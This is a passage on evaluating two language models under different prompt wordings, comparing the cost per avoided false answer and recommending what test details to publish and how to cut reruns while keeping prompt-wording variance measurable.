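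On Model A, the structured prompt costs $5 more per 1,000 answers and prevents 80 false ones, or about 6 cents for each. Switching from there to Model B with its default prompt costs another $2, halves the number of false answers from 200 to 100, and adds 200 correct ones. If the company can use either model, switching is better value, provided that customers will wait two seconds longer. The company could make this comparison only because it tested both models under both prompts.

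The company should publish these tables with the ten wordings, the questions or a description of them, the grading instructions, the dated model versions and the dates of the runs. When a provider replaces either model, the company can rerun the same test before relying on the old 8-point figure. If rerunning all the wordings costs too much, it should reduce the runs per wording before it drops any wordings. For Model A's default prompt, going from four runs to one would add only 1.5 to a variance of 28.5, whereas testing a single wording would leave no way to measure the spread across wordings.
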